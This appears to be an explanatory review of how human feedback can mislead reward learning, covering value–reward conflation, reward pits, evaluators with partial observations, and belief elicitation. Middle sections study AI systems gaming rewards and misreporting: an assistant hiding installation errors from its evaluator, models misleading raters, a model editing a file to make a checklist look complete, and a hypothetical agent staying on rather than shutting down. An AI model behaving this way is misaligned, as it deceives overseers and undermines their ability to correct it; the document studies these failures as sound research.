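| 0.1 | 0.9 | 19.95 | 0.55 | 0.9 | Stay at the means |
| 1 | 18 | 19.5 | 0.99 | 18 | Stay at the means |

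At a degree of 0.1, the learned rewards are 0, 0.9 and 19.95, while the true rewards are 0, −1 and 20. The agent picks the worst policy available, because it can collect 0.9 on every step at the means but 19.95 only once in 38 steps. Anyone who inspected the learned rewards would probably still be satisfied with them, since the end is worth over twenty times as much as the means.

The switch happens at a degree of about 0.08. When $M$ is large and $\varepsilon$ is small, the switching point is roughly $\varepsilon + 1/M$, so a rarer exit or a bigger prize makes the agent more sensitive to the mistake. A bigger prize has this effect because it also raises the value of the means, and with it the reward that the learner wrongly assigns to them.

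The paper's first theorem states this as a limit. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough, every policy that is best under the learned reward has a true average of −1. The proof uses far more extreme numbers than are necessary for the mistake to occur. For a degree of 0.1, it requires $M$ above 900 and $\varepsilon$ below 1/30, but the agent in the table already fails with $M$ at 20.

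### What standard learning recovers

The second theorem explains how a learner could arrive at such a reward function. It supposes that people score clips by bootstrapped return and that the learner assumes partial return. Each comparison shows two single steps from the same state $s_0$, one leading to $s_1$ and the other to $s_1'$. The person's preference then depends on

$$\big[r(s_0) + V(s_1)\big] - \big[r(s_0) + V(s_1')\big] = V(s_1) - V(s_1').$$

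The learner counts the reward of every state in a clip, including the last, so it explains the same preference by $\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1')$. With unlimited data, this difference must match the difference in the person's value function between the two states. If a chain of comparisons links every state to every other, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so the learner has recovered the person's expectations of future benefit but not her goal itself.

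In the three-state example, she would compare arriving at the means with remaining in the common state, and staying at the means with going on to the end. She prefers the end to the means by 1.5 points of value, so she picks the end 82 per cent of the time. The learner infers that the end is only 1.5 points more rewarding than the means, but the true gap is 21 points.

She prefers the means to the common state by 18 points, so she would choose the common state about once in 66 million comparisons. No real data set could measure a preference that strong, but the agent goes wrong even without an accurate estimate. Given the gap of 1.5, any learned advantage of the means over the common state above 0.05 is enough to keep the agent at the means.

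The third theorem puts these results together. If the person's values are correct and the comparisons are of this single-step kind, the learned reward selects the worst policy for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, provided that

$$M > \frac{1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}{1-\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1/36, this means any $M$ above 1.03, and the trip is worth making only if $M$ is above 1. So the prize doesn't have to be large when the learner completely mistakes value for reward.

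Real clips last longer than one step. A longer clip contains more rewards but still only one final state, so the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy say that severe misalignment follows in this case too, but they don't prove it, and the mixture need not have the exact form in their definition. They concede that the definition is probably too strict to hold in practice. The theorems about learning also assume that people use bootstrapped return, and experiments on people provide little evidence that they do.

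### Where the mistake is costly

According to the paper, two properties make an environment sensitive to conflation:

- Some states offer high reward but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states offer high value, and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

The 5-by-5 grid used to test the Alignment Theorem lacks the first property. The robot can stay in the goal corner forever, and that corner has both the highest reward and the highest value. A learner that mistook value for reward would still send the robot to the corner and keep it there.

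Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy give three examples in which they think both properties hold. One comes from an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Finishing the level ends the game, so the agent can never return to its goal, but it can stand at the top of the ladder indefinitely, as an agent trained on a learned reward did.

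The other two examples are hypothetical. In one, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, first for a minute and then for longer. If the AI learned its reward from choices between therapists' transcripts, it might get reward for each short success. A cured patient stops coming, so the AI would get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. The company selling it would notice and correct this, but the AI might then start repeating some other intermediate step.

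In the last example, a person wants an agent to shut down. A learner that confuses value with reward rewards the agent for steps towards shutting down, so the agent stays on to keep earning those rewards. People who worry about AI systems resisting shutdown usually argue that staying on helps with almost any goal, but here the agent would stay on because its designers had rewarded it for preparing to shut down.

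The ladder is the only one of these examples that has happened, and the case is weaker than it looks. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes taking the reward model from a successful run, freezing it, and training a new agent on it from scratch. In three of the nine games, the learned reward rose as the game score collapsed.

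They took each model from the best of several runs but had only one run with human labels, so the labels behind the ladder were probably synthetic, made by a program that compared game scores. If so, this learner came to reward the ladder without any human expectations, and is similar in that way to the learner that Christiano and colleagues described.

### Does rewarding the means just speed up learning?

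A reward for the means may still be harmless or even useful, because it leads the agent along the route a person would take. In the driving game *Enduro*, for example, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes other cars, so it has trouble learning from the true score. Christiano and colleagues found that human labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and that agents trained on their labels did better than agents trained with the same algorithm on the true score. Evolution may have worked in a similar way, since people want food and play for their own sake, though both affect reproduction only indirectly.

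Results from other games were the opposite. Ibarz and colleagues told their labellers to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, which lasted under two seconds, but the labellers still preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This produced what the researchers call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated some fruitless behaviour. Human labels did clearly worse than synthetic ones in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and better only in *Beamrider*. The researchers attribute the worse results to the labellers' attempts to guide the agent. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, labelling errors also mattered, as did the labellers' dislike of seeing the character die, which the game score does not penalise.

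This is better evidence than the ladder that people's expectations get into a learned reward and damage it. The researchers found that agents persistently exploited loopholes only when the reward model was frozen, and they recommend that people keep labelling during training so that they can mark down a stalled agent. The reward pits complicate this remedy because they appeared in runs where people were still labelling.

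Designers who write rewards by hand have had similar trouble. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy recall a boat-racing agent that earned reward for hitting targets along the course. It drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished a lap. Another agent earned reward for steering a bicycle closer to a goal and learned to circle it at varying distances.

### Paying for progress and taking it back

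There is a safe way to reward progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a designer can add a reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever the agent goes from $s$ to $s'$, without changing which policy is optimal. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function that gives each state a number. The algebra for clips that start in the same state used this addition with $\gamma = 1$. The added rewards again cancel along a trajectory, and with $\gamma$ below 1 only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. That amount is the same for every policy, because the agent has no control over where it starts.

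The three-state example shows how potential-based shaping differs from conflation. If the potential is 0 at the common state, 18 at the means and 19.5 at the end, with no discounting, the agent gains 18 when it reaches the means and another 1.5 when it reaches the end, then loses 19.5 when it returns to the common state. A full round adds nothing, so the average reward is still 0.5. Staying at the means also adds nothing, so the agent still gets −1 per step there and does better by leaving.

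A learner that mistakes value for reward uses the same numbers but gives a reward of 18 for every step the agent spends at the means and never subtracts any of it later, so the agent is rewarded for being at the means instead of for getting there. The bicycle is a similar case. Riding in circles yields a net reward only if the reward for moving closer is larger than the penalty for moving away. If both came from a potential function, they would cancel over each lap.

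Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of this kind to added rewards that cannot be derived from a potential. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, rewards derived from a potential are the only safe additions. Any other addition risks making a worse policy look best.

People who judge actions by their advantage supply the safe kind of reward. In the example, moving has an advantage of 0 everywhere, while staying has an advantage of −0.5 in the common state and −1.5 at the means. An agent that treated these numbers as rewards would always move. But this safety seems fragile. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* cites 2024 work by Knox and colleagues, who found that agents did poorly on a set of tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. It also cites a 2015 study by Ho and colleagues, in which people's feedback often reflected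 how good an action was. A learner that treated such feedback as immediate reward could lead an agent to stay in unrewarding states.

### When the means do not lead to the end

Suppose Alice dislikes vegetable juice but chooses it over ice cream because she thinks it is healthy, when it actually contains as much sugar. An assistant that infers she likes the juice will keep serving it. If she had been right about the juice, this mistake would at least have kept her healthy. Because she was wrong, she gets a drink she dislikes and no benefit.

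The proof of the single-step result in the extended version of the paper works for any value function, including one based on false beliefs. In that case, the learner assigns reward to states that the person wrongly expects to lead to good outcomes.

In the row of eight cells with a treasure at the right-hand end, an owner who knows about the wall on the left values the cell next to the treasure at 9 and the leftmost cell at 3. If these values become rewards for each step, the robot hovers near the treasure and never takes it, because taking it would end the task. An owner who thinks the row wraps around values both cells at 9. Starting from the second cell, her robot goes left and collects 9 points on every step by pushing against the wall.

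Both robots fail, but the hovering robot is one or two steps from the treasure, and its owner can see that something has gone wrong. The other robot is seven steps away, and its pushing may look to its owner like a good attempt to get through. More labels from her would not help until she noticed the wall, because she would keep approving the move that the learner already rewards too much.

Using the owner's mistaken values as a potential would avoid this, because even an inaccurate potential doesn't change which policy is best. Going right would still be the best policy in this row, although the robot might take longer to learn it if the potential first drew it left.

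## False beliefs about what the agent did or can do

The owner who thought the treasure row wrapped around was wrong about the grid, but she saw correctly where the robot went. People who train an agent with their feedback often don't see its behaviour correctly. In a 2017 simulation, researchers wanted a robot hand to grasp a ball and had evaluators judge it from video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed from the camera's angle to be holding it, so the evaluators wrongly believed it had succeeded and approved. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* uses this case to show how sincere feedback that reflects the right goal can still reward the wrong behaviour.

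Such gaps are common when users can't see what software is doing. A chatbot may read several web pages before it answers, and the user who gives the answer a thumbs-up has usually read none of them.

### Scoring what the evaluator sees

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees only part of a trajectory and fills in the rest. Let $h$ be everything the agent did, $G(h)$ the total reward it earned by the evaluator's own standards, and $O(h)$ the part she sees. From what she sees, she forms a belief $B(h'|O(h))$, which gives a probability to each trajectory $h'$ that might have happened. Her score for the behaviour is the average reward under that belief:

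$$G_{\text{obs}}(h) = \sum_{h'} B(h'\,|\,O(h))\,G(h').$$

She gives the same score to two trajectories that look the same to her, however different they really are. The logistic choice formula then turns her scores into choices.

Standard RLHF assumes that she saw each trajectory in full. If she had, unlimited comparisons would determine $G$ up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. When she sees only part of each trajectory, the same procedure learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ and treats it as $G$, so the agent learns to do whatever looks best to her on average. Lang and colleagues prove this for the case where each state always produces the same observation, and extend the result to direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy from comparisons without first learning a reward function.

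### A hidden error message

Their main example is an assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads a log of the results. It first installs graphics card drivers, which always works. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the card. If it tries, it can either let the log record any error or add a short command that suppresses error messages.

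The drivers are worth 1 point to the evaluator, and a working copy of CUDA is worth 10 points. She loses 5 points if an installation fails, and a little more if the assistant hides the failure, because she then has to discover it herself. Lang and colleagues do not specify the size of this extra penalty, so this example assumes it is 1 point.

If a log mentions only the drivers, either the assistant stopped after installing them, which is worth 1 point, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. If she thinks these are equally likely, she gives the log a score of −2. She gives an honest record of a failure 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises the score by two points, even though it makes the result one point worse.

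The table shows each policy's average when CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time and when it installs successfully 10% of the time. "Suspicion" is the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when only the drivers appear in the log.

| Chance that CUDA installs | What the assistant does after the drivers | True average | Average score at 50% suspicion | Average score at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
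| 50% | Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Tries, with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Tries, with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Tries, with errors shown | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Tries, with errors hidden | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the assistant should try to install it and show any errors. An evaluator who is 50 per cent suspicious trains the assistant to hide errors instead, because hiding them earns an average score of 4.5 and showing them earns 3.5. She would have to be more than 83 per cent suspicious for showing them to score higher.

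When CUDA rarely installs, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But stopping leaves the same log as a failed CUDA installation with its errors hidden, so the evaluator gives both the same score. If her suspicion of a cover-up is 90 per cent, the assistant learns to attempt the installation with errors shown, even though it will probably fail. If she is less suspicious, the assistant makes the same attempt but hides the errors. No level of suspicion trains it to stop, because an attempt with errors hidden scores the same as stopping if it fails and has a 1 in 10 chance of success, which she scores at 11.

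Lang and colleagues show that if the evaluator knew the assistant's exact policy and the environment, and reasoned perfectly, her average score for that policy would be correct even if she saw no log. They call this case unrealistic, and training makes it harder to achieve because the policy keeps changing. Suppose the assistant has never hidden an error and the evaluator knows this. She is then right to read a short log as a sign that it stopped, but because she trusts the log, hiding an error would raise the assistant's score.

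### Looking good at the expense of being good

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, usually the truly best one. They first separate the evaluator's errors by direction. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which the evaluator's score exceeds the true reward, or zero if it doesn't, and the underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which it falls short, or zero if it doesn't. Their averages over everything the policy might do are $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$.

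- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and also gets a higher average score.
- It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but earns less true reward.

The assistant that hides errors when CUDA installs half the time is a case of deceptive inflation. The evaluator overestimates it by 1.5 points on average, and she wouldn't have overestimated it if it had shown its errors. The doomed attempt at 90 per cent suspicion is a case of overjustification. The assistant would have earned 3.5 points more by stopping, but the evaluator would have underestimated it by 5.4 points.

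Overjustification can take time from more useful work, though it sounds less objectionable because it leaves the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting describing the past week's work to a supervisor, when fifteen minutes would be enough. The supervisor learns more about that week, but they have no time left to plan the next one.

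Their main theorem concerns policies that standard RLHF would select but that are not truly best. Compared with any truly best policy that RLHF would not select, such a policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. If $J$ is a policy's average true reward and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average score, then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

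The selected policy has a higher score than the best policy but a lower true reward. The error terms must account for the difference, so the selected policy must produce more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy. More overestimation combined with the higher score is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation combined with the lower true reward is called overjustification.

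Neither definition mentions what the agent intends, and an agent can meet the definition of deceptive inflation by doing nothing. In another example, the assistant has installed Python and can also install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful installation does not appear in the log unless the assistant asks for a detailed report, which the evaluator would prefer not to read. She gains 5 points if NumPy is installed and loses 1 if the attempt fails. Suppose she also loses 1 point when a successful installation comes with a detailed report, and the installation works half the time. Compared with stopping after Python, trying to install NumPy is then worth 2 points on average without the report and 1.5 with it.

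If the person reading the log thinks a short log means a 90 per cent chance that NumPy is installed, the assistant learns to skip the installation and gets an average score of 4.5. The log contains nothing false, but she overestimates the result by 4.5 points. If she thinks the chance is only 10 per cent, the assistant learns to install NumPy with the report she didn't want. In either case, it never learns to install NumPy quietly, which would be best, because a quiet installation leaves the same log as no installation when it succeeds and an error when it fails.

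Lang and colleagues checked the predicted switching points by training agents on feedback from simulated evaluators with different levels of trust and different penalties. In the CUDA example the agents switched exactly where the theory predicted, and in the NumPy example they did so with four exceptions. Such close agreement is expected because the simulated evaluators followed the model's formula. The experiments did not test how closely real evaluators follow it. Lang and colleagues concede that people do not really calculate average rewards over possible trajectories, but they expect the practical problems to be at least as bad.

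### When a known belief reveals the goal

If the evaluator's belief $B$ is known, the learner can look for rewards that would produce her score given what she thought had happened, rather than what really happened.

This works in the NumPy example. The learner can infer what Python alone is worth to her from other logs that have only one explanation. Suppose she scores the short log half a point higher than that. If the learner is given her estimate that silent success has a 1 in 10 chance, it can divide 0.5 by 0.1 to find that NumPy is worth 5 points to her. It can then train the assistant to install NumPy quietly, even though she scores every quiet installation poorly.

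This does not work in the CUDA example, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the evaluator thinks both explanations are equally likely, her choices reveal only the average of their rewards, which is 10. That average fits a reward of 10 for either kind of success, but it also fits 0 for a success with errors shown and 20 for one with errors hidden. An assistant trained on the second pair of rewards would hide its errors, and no further feedback of this kind could correct it.

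Lang and colleagues describe everything that remains undetermined. A return function $\tilde G$ predicts exactly the same choices as the true one if and only if

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ meets two conditions. Some reward function must produce it, and it must average out to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever she observes. If only $G' = 0$ meets both conditions, her feedback determines the returns up to a constant. In the CUDA example, $G'$ can take 10 points from one kind of success and add 10 to the other. This is a worse ambiguity than the one that comes from potential-based rewards, because $G'$ can change which policy is best.

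In four tests with a simulated evaluator, a standard learner never found the best policy, while a learner that knew the evaluator's belief found it in three. The better-informed learner failed in the CUDA example at 50 per cent suspicion, where it still hid errors. Lang and colleagues attribute one of its three successes to luck, because the feedback in that test was also ambiguous. They also give an example in which some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than the standard method. Knowing what the evaluator believes therefore doesn't guarantee improvement unless the learner has a safe way to choose among the return functions that fit.

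The learner will never know the evaluator's belief exactly. Skalse and Abate found that even an arbitrarily small error in an assumed transition model could ruin an inferred reward. But Lang and colleagues found that when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error about the belief causes only a small error in the inferred returns. The error about the belief may have to be very small, however. In the NumPy example, if the evaluator gives silent success a 10 per cent chance but the learner thinks she gives it 5 per cent, the learner divides 0.5 by 0.05 and concludes that NumPy is worth 10 points, twice the real figure.

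### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, assumes that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand is holding the ball. Nobody watching the hand assigns probabilities to every possible sequence of finger positions. "Scalable oversight" is the problem of supervising AI systems that can do things their supervisors cannot check.

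A belief model in their sense has four parts:

1. a list of the features the evaluator thinks in;
2. a rule that gives the true strength of each feature in any trajectory, which they call her ontology;
3. a rule that gives the strength she believes each feature has, given what she observes;
4. any limits on which rewards she might attach to the features.

The true return is the sum of each feature's true strength multiplied by its reward. Her feedback is the same sum, but with the strengths she believes the features have. The learner has to find the rewards.

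Suppose the hand stops in front of the ball after 3 seconds, and the evaluator thinks it has grasped the ball and gives it 2 points. On another occasion she thinks it has grasped the ball after 1 second and gives it 4. If a grasp is worth $g$ points and each second is worth $t$, then $g + 3t = 2$ and $g + t = 4$, so a grasp adds 5 points and each second subtracts 1. The learner can infer these values even if the hand never touched the ball, provided it has information about what she believed and her beliefs vary enough to separate the effects of grasping and time. If she had believed that every clip showed a grasp after 3 seconds, the learner could infer only that a grasp and 3 seconds were together worth 2 points.

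Lang and Forré call a model of a human evaluator's beliefs complete when her feedback determines the return of every possible trajectory. This holds if her beliefs about the observations span all the combinations of features possible in the environment. Completeness can fail if a robot hand sometimes knocks over a glass outside the camera's view. If the evaluator never believes that a glass has fallen, her ratings contain no information about how much she would mind.

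Features also allow for mistakes by people who see everything. A person can read every line of an attempted proof and still not be able to tell whether it is correct. The model of Lang and colleagues treats her as fully informed, unless "observation" is stretched to mean what she understands. In the newer model, the feature "correct" has one strength in the proof itself and another in her mind.

Nobody has a list of the features another person thinks in, so Lang and Forré ask when a learner can use a different model in place of the true belief model. They say that a model *covers* the true one if it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true one allows. A learner whose model is complete and covers the true one will still infer the right returns.

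For instance, the evaluator may think only of "holding the ball", while the learner's model distinguishes a firm grip from a loose one. The learner can translate by adding the two together, and can represent the evaluator's goal by giving both the same reward. Lang and Forré show that a linear translation like this is enough for covering, as long as it also fits the evaluator's beliefs about what she sees.

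Covering and completeness trade off against each other. A model with thousands of features is more likely to cover the way somebody thinks, but each extra feature adds a reward to infer. If all the evaluator's ratings concern firm grips, they don't determine the reward for a loose grip in the more detailed model. Restricting the possible rewards can help. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, the person's features are unchanged by certain symmetries of the environment, and assuming that the rewards are too makes the learner's model complete.

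They suggest taking the features from a large trained model. Researchers already use sparse autoencoders, networks that linearly translate a language model's internal representations into features people can interpret. If a model represents the things people care about, a linear translation might also map its features to theirs. The model would need adapting, because the learner has to account for what the evaluator believes, including her mistakes. If she misses the gap between the hand and the ball, for example, a model that detects it would describe the scene rather than her view of it.

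Lang and Forré present this as a preliminary proposal in a theoretical paper. Whether a trained model's features cover anyone's beliefs is an empirical question. It would be hard to answer, because covering concerns all the goals a person might have, and an experimenter can usually compare the model with only a few stated goals.

### Approval and correctness in language models

In some experiments, language models behave in ways that resemble deceptive inflation. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues of question answering and programming, in which models misled people into overestimating their performance when those people lacked the time or expertise to evaluate the answers. Lang and colleagues cite the same study as detailed evidence that such behaviour emerges from RLHF.

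This supports the part of the theory that matters most in practice, that training on people's judgements can reward a model for seeming right. It also helps to exclude the explanation that raters approve of wrong answers because they like the confident style. If they did, the gap between approval and correctness would reflect their tastes rather than a false belief that the answers are correct.

The theorem makes a more specific claim, because it compares the trained policy with the best one available. Nobody knows the best policy for a language model, so experimenters have to compare it with something else, such as the model before training, which can give a different result. Suppose the assistant in the CUDA example used to stop after the drivers and then learned to hide errors. At even odds of success and 50 per cent suspicion, its score would rise by 6.5 points and its true average by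 2, so the training would have done some good even though approval rose more than real performance. The theorem also doesn't predict the size of the gap, which depends on what each evaluator believes and what the model can hide.

A separate experiment by Denison and colleagues, also from 2024, used a simulated evaluator instead of a human. A language model modified a file without the evaluator's knowledge and made a checklist appear complete. This resembles the hidden error message, but it shows what a model can do to an evaluator that checks only what the researchers programmed it to check.

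Overjustification would look different from either of these results. A coding assistant might fill its answer with pages of unnecessary test output because evaluators distrust short answers. To detect overjustification, an experimenter would have to know what the user would want from an assistant she trusted.

### Judging an action by what the agent will do next

An evaluator can see everything an agent did and still misjudge what it will do next. In Dandekar and colleagues' example of a car on a cliff road, an evaluator who sees a clip of skilled driving may recommend a route that the trained car can't handle.

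They change Knox and colleagues' regret model by replacing the best possible actions with the policy $\pi$ that the person imagines the agent will follow after training. The advantage of an action is then $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$ instead of $Q_*(s,a) - V_*(s)$.

An evaluator's preference between actions can depend on how well she expects the agent to act later. For example, she may be comparing a safe action that earns nothing with one that leads to a fork where the agent can win or lose a point. If she imagines perfect play, she prefers the risky action. But the safe action is better if the trained agent would take the losing branch more than half the time. The agent chooses the branch, but the evaluator has to treat the fork as a gamble because her feedback concerns only the earlier choice.

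Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief for a person comparing a fixed set of clips as the one that would lead her to preferences that train the best policy any labelling of those clips could produce. If she could give unlimited feedback without errors to an agent capable of any policy, she should assume that the agent will play perfectly. If the data or the agent's abilities are limited, she may do better to assume that it will play less well.

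They then limit how much a wrong belief can cost. Suppose her estimate of one action's value differs by $\delta$ from the estimate under the ideal belief. If she compares single steps without error, and the agent then does what she prefers in every state, the trained policy earns at least

$$J^* - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $J^*$ is what it would have earned under the ideal belief and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

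The guarantee is weak. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent, which has had no feedback about the fork, always takes the losing branch. The risky action is worth −0.9, but an evaluator who assumes the agent will play perfectly thinks it is worth 0.9, so $\delta$ is 1.8. The bound allows a loss of up to 18, but the agent loses only 0.9 by taking the risky action. The bound is so much larger because it also covers agents that repeat the same mistake at every step, while this agent makes it once.

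### Should the evaluator assume a perfect agent?

Dandekar and colleagues tested this on a 7-by-7 grid with a goal and two cliffs. At each step, the agent acted at random with probability $\epsilon$. A simulated evaluator believed this probability was $\epsilon'$, which could be wrong. She compared 100 random trajectories, assuming that the agent would act as well as possible whenever it wasn't acting at random. The researchers trained the agent directly on her preferences, without a separate reward function. The table shows the average return.

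| Evaluator's belief about random actions | Agent never acts at random | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Dandekar and colleagues conclude that it is often suboptimal for evaluators to assume the agent is perfect. The two noisiest agents did worse under that assumption than under the correct belief, because they learned to walk along the cliffs, where they often fell.

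However, assuming perfect play lost only 0.4 points with the third agent and 1.1 with the fourth, whereas underestimating a perfect agent lost between 4.4 and 6.2. For an agent that acts at random 10 per cent of the time, that assumption did better than the correct belief by 1.6 points. It also had the highest average across the four agents, so an evaluator who did not know how able the agent was would have done best here by assuming that it was perfect.

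Assumptions closer to the truth did not always work better. With the noisiest agent, assuming 10 per cent randomness gave clearly worse results than assuming none. One small grid can't settle how evaluators should think, but these results support the general advice less than they support the narrower point that the best assumption depends on the agent.

The experiment also shows a drawback of having evaluators adjust to the agent. Preferences that assume the agent acts randomly half the time are right for an agent that does, but when the researchers used them to train a perfect agent, it earned 3.47 instead of 7.92. The evaluator's goal was the same in every cell of the table, but her preferences also reflected a judgement of ability that was wrong for this agent.

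A learner that recovered her goal separately would avoid this problem, because it would have estimates of how much she minds a fall and a longer walk, and could use them to work out whether a given agent should keep away from the edge. The ideal belief that Dandekar and colleagues define is specific to one agent and one set of comparisons, so a company that improves its car after collecting feedback would need either new feedback or a way to remove the effect of the old car's clumsiness from the learned reward.

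### A crash before the questions

Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether real people take an agent's ability into account. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One watched a video of a simulated car obeying traffic laws, avoiding obstacles and overtaking safely. Another watched the car drift between lanes and crash. The third saw no video.

Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, and both clips in a pair had the same duration and route. In one, the car drove faster, in a way that could end badly if it made a mistake, while in the other it drove more cautiously. The instructions said the answers would help improve a self-driving car, which was meant to encourage people to think about how it would drive in future.

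The researchers recruited 259 people, kept the 146 who passed two attention checks, and dropped eight at random so that each group had 46. They analysed each person's average answer, using only answers given with extreme confidence.

People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we picked one person from each group at random, the chance that the one who saw the crash preferred more cautious driving would be 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other did. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video (p = 0.23 for the crash and 0.85 for the safe drive). The study therefore shows that the two videos had different effects, but not how far either changed people's initial views.

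It is less clear that beliefs about the car caused the difference. Before comparing clips, participants who had watched a video wrote down which skills the car should learn. The language model GPT-4 rated how safe these comments implied the car was, and its ratings were lower for the crash group. This suggests that the crash lowered people's opinion of the car. But watching a crash may also make crashes seem worse or bring them to mind, and either could make people cautious about a car they think is fully capable. The trial with Elfie had the same weakness, but its researchers at least used mediation analysis.

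The confidence filter could also have biased the comparison, because people reported their confidence after they had seen the video. If the crash made hesitant people less sure of themselves, the filter would remove different kinds of answers from the two groups, which could explain some of the difference between them. Dandekar and colleagues defend the filter by arguing that unsure answers in online studies often come from people who have stopped paying attention.

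They did not train a car on the answers. A standard learner that did would attribute the crash group's caution to a dislike of fast driving, and would train any car to avoid driving fast, no matter how well the car could drive.

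## Ways to keep beliefs from distorting inferred goals

The observer who watched the commuter choose between the bridge and roads of various lengths learned that the probability she assigns to a collapse, multiplied by her dislike of one, is 10 points. The obvious next step is to ask her how likely she thinks a collapse is. If she says 1 in 10, he can divide and find that her dislike of a collapse is 100 points. He could also act before she chooses, by telling her the true risk, showing her what each choice leads to, or changing the question he asks her.

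### Asking people what they expect

Since Manski recommended surveys of expectations, economists have combined people's stated probabilities with their choices. In *Pill, Patch, or Shot?*, Delavande (2008) did this for birth control. She asked women how likely they thought outcomes such as pregnancy and infection were, and used the answers to estimate how much each outcome mattered to them. An earlier version of the study reported that the women's expectations matched real outcomes on average but varied widely, so assuming that every woman knew the true rates would have been wrong for many of them.

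Nearly all the women in her analysis already used modern contraception, so the analysis could not explain why other women use none. Miller, de Paula and Valente (2025) studied that question in southern Mozambique in *Subjective expectations and demand for contraception*. About a quarter of married women of childbearing age in sub-Saharan Africa say they do not want a pregnancy but use no contraception. An observer who assumes these women know the risk will conclude that they do not much mind getting pregnant or strongly dislike contraception. They may instead think they are unlikely to conceive.

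The survey went as follows:

1. The researchers screened 758 women and kept 651 who were living with a partner, were not pregnant, and did not want a child in the next two years.
2. Each woman practised expressing chances out of 20 by placing dried beans on a grid. The practice questions concerned familiar events, such as going to the market in the next two days or two weeks, so that interviewers could comment on inconsistent answers.
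3. For every method she knew, and for using no method, she gave the chance of pregnancy within a year, of infection, of various side effects, of her partner approving, and of several other outcomes.
4. The researchers fitted a choice model that gives each outcome a weight for how much it matters.

A simplified version with one outcome shows how the last step separates goals from beliefs. If a woman thinks that her chance of pregnancy is $q_0$ without contraception and $q_1$ with it, the logistic choice formula gives

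$$\log\frac{P(\text{use})}{P(\text{not use})} = w\,(q_0 - q_1) - c,$$

where $w$ is how much she minds a pregnancy and $c$ covers everything else she dislikes about the method. Suppose some women think that contraception lowers the risk by 30 percentage points and others think that it lowers it by 75. If the log odds of use are 0.9 higher in the second group, and the groups are otherwise alike, then $w$ is 0.9/0.45 = 2.

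Forty per cent of the women underestimated the risk of pregnancy without contraception. The fitted model predicts that correcting this belief would raise contraceptive use by 6.7 percentage points among them and by 2.7 points overall. Most women also greatly underestimated how well hormonal methods work, but correcting that error would have a negligible effect. As in the footbridge case, the size of a false belief is a poor guide to how much it changes behaviour. The model predicts a rise of only 1.1 points if contraceptives became free and instantly available, and 7.5 points if women were sure of their partners' approval.

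Stated probabilities have errors of their own. Miller and colleagues asked for answers out of 20 because they are more precise than answers out of 10, but they still move in steps of 5 per cent. If the commuter thought the chance of collapse was 7 per cent, she would have to place one bean or two. The observer would infer from her choices that $pK$ is 7, and then that a fall loses her 140 points or 70, when the real figure is 100. Twenty beans are too few to express a risk of 1 in 1,000.

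Sample selection raises another difficulty. Miller and colleagues concede that when a woman says whether she wants another child, her answer may already reflect how costly she thinks contraception would be, so even the question about her goal may partly measure a belief.

### When beliefs and tastes go together

The calculation of $w$ also assumed that the two groups of women were otherwise alike. But women who dislike contraception may be more inclined to think they don't need it, in which case the estimate of how much they mind a pregnancy will partly reflect that dislike.

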